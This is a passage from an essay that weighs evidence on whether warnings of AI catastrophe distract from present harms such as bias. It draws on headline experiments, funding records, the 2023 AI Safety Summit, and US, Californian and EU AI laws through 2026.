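Coverage of AI also favours danger. *"What they're not telling you about ChatGPT"* (Roe and Perkins, 2023) found that impending danger was the most common theme in British headlines from early 2023. Price notes that discussion of existential risk from AI had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by that autumn, but he also cites a *Washington Post* article from the same period that called it "a purely hypothetical risk". Coverage of a danger can include much scepticism about it, so counting headlines about doom doesn't show how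 many readers came to believe in the danger.

Attention can also fade quickly. Google searches about existential risk from AI rose sharply in the spring of 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and the open letters that followed, then fell back within months. Road safety doesn't see surges like that, but its agencies receive money every year regardless of public interest.

### Testing the distraction claim with headlines

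*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of whether warnings about catastrophe make people care less about present harms. It reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 British people in the second experiment.

Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, others read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

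Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they couldn't choose their predictions to fit the results. With 69 hypotheses, a few false ones could appear true by chance, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests.

Participants who read the warnings rated AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also rated it as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Whichever headlines they had read, participants in the third experiment thought present harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

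In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment, a difference that large would occur by chance about 5.1% of the time, just over the usual 5% limit. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11, with a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. The average of the two is a fall of about 0.15 points, which could well be chance. So the experiments don't rule out a small distraction effect, but they make a large one among ordinary readers unlikely.

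*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post, cites the study as support for its view that different worries about AI tend to reinforce one another. It also notes that Emma Hoes called catastrophe "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result, so she was clearly not trying to help the people who worry about it.

The ratings are limited evidence because participants didn't have to choose between dangers and could rate them all at ten. A committee chair who gives a hearing to loss of control can't also give it to biased hiring software, and an editor has limited space on the front page. Reading five headlines once is also very different from hearing the same warnings for three years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) treats the experiments as evidence about public concern and leaves open whether talk of catastrophe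 affects funding, regulation and institutions' agendas.

### Funders, searches and summits

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. In their version, such talk is supposed to distract by increasing hype and investment, helping technology executives dominate the policy debate, letting companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

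For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success more likely caused both the investment and the worry. Executives had influence over policy long before anyone discussed AI extinction. They also point out that in 2024 Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, which seems inconsistent with trying to keep people's attention on the distant future.

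Swoboda and six co-authors conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", but they accept that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about present harms might want developers to focus on removing bias and abuse from training data, which would do little to prevent an AI takeover. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. His affiliation doesn't make the analysis wrong. Critics could rebut it by showing that one of the four effects has taken attention from present harms.

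Much of their evidence comes from an analysis of events in 2023 that covered policy, Google searches, social media followers, charitable grants and the history of environmentalism. Its findings are useful, but most are weaker than they seem.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued five months after the statement on extinction, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. Searches for several prominent critics of AI and for "algorithmic bias" held steady or rose after the surge of interest in extinction, and critics of the industry gained Twitter followers faster than before. In a statistical model of the searches, most of the estimated effects of interest in extinction were too small to distinguish from zero. The model estimated that searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 standard deviations and that searches for the Algorithmic Justice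 League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by the same amount. But it assumes that nothing other than general interest in AI drove both kinds of search, which is hard to believe in the year after ChatGPT appeared.

Grants are the most concrete evidence of whether one concern displaces the other. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 (about $114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. But these foundations were already committed to social justice and weren't funding research on extinction, so the two concerns were hardly competing for their money. A government department or a new donor choosing between the two kinds of work would be a better test.

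Environmental history is the weakest of the five. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of the world's deaths. Rich countries have reduced it while also worrying about climate change, but they might have reduced it faster without that worry. Most had also begun to clean their air before climate change became a major political issue, so the two concerns weren't competing for the same money at the same time.

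Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process set the terms of the international debate around technical safety and catastrophe. In their view this left a "visibility gap", in which governments overlooked harms that researchers had already documented. Headline experiments can't settle this version of the claim that one concern displaces the other.

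One review of 167 papers sorted the harms they describe into 14 categories, covering individuals, society and the natural world. Bias and discrimination came up especially often. The review is good evidence that researchers knew about these harms, but it doesn't measure whether governments would have done more about them if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The summit's agenda supports part of their case. Three of its four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international bodies and national laws were better suited to dealing with present harms. This division is reasonable if the other bodies do the work, but ministers attend few summits on AI.

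The strongest evidence that one concern displaces the other comes from a later British decision. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. But the institute also set up a team on criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which is a present harm. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee had earlier said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though it didn't rule out catastrophe.

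The same article objects that both sides mostly discuss the worries of rich countries, citing disinformation campaigns in Kenya that were causing harm before modern chatbots existed. The objection also applies well to road deaths, since most happen in poorer countries and an American or British budget table contains almost no information about them.

### Laws and accords since mid-2025

The examples in these studies mostly date from 2023 and 2024. If warnings of catastrophe were drawing attention away from present harms, the effect should be easier to see in later laws, because the warnings had grown louder by then.

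| Measure | Date | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, United States | Signed May 2025; removal duty from May 2026 | Present harms: intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones |
| SB 53, California | September 2025 | Catastrophe: safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers |
| SB 243, California | October 2025 | Present harms: companion chatbots, especially for children and suicidal users |
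| RAISE Act, New York | Signed December 2025; in force January 2027 | Catastrophe: similar duties to SB 53 |
| AI Act, European Union | In stages since 2025; amended July 2026 | Both |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Mostly the dangers of the most advanced AI; voluntary |

The two Californian laws can be compared unusually closely. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk but signed several on deepfakes. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a less strict law on catastrophic risk, which defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires companies to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. His new support for a law on catastrophic risk didn't stop him from acting on a harm that had already led to lawsuits.

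The European record is less reassuring, because the rules most relevant to catastrophe took effect on time while many of those on present harms were delayed. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control. Its main duties for AI used in areas such as hiring and credit were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

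That is the order we would expect if the distraction claim were right, but the European Commission said it wanted the delay because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready and because it wanted to reduce costs for business. The amendments also banned AI-made sexual images of children, and of people without their consent, from December 2026. Showing that concern about extinction caused the delay would require evidence that it influenced the Commission. The complaints about cost came mainly from companies.

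The White House Accord is the clearest case of attention going to advanced AI. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It barely addresses discrimination or jobs. But the accord isn't legally binding, so it is a weak example of serious action on catastrophic risks.

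In American politics, the two concerns have often had the same opponents. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed multi-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Child-safety campaigners and people worried about catastrophe had both fought the ban because it threatened the laws each group wanted. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, but laws like SB 53 were open to the same kind of challenge.

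These laws don't show what legislators would have done if nobody had warned of extinction. A better test would count the hours committees spent on each subject before and after the warnings of 2023, and compare countries where the warnings got more attention with those where they got less. It would need to include road safety as well as AI, because a transport committee that spends months on robotaxis may have less time for speed limits, whatever its members think about extinction.
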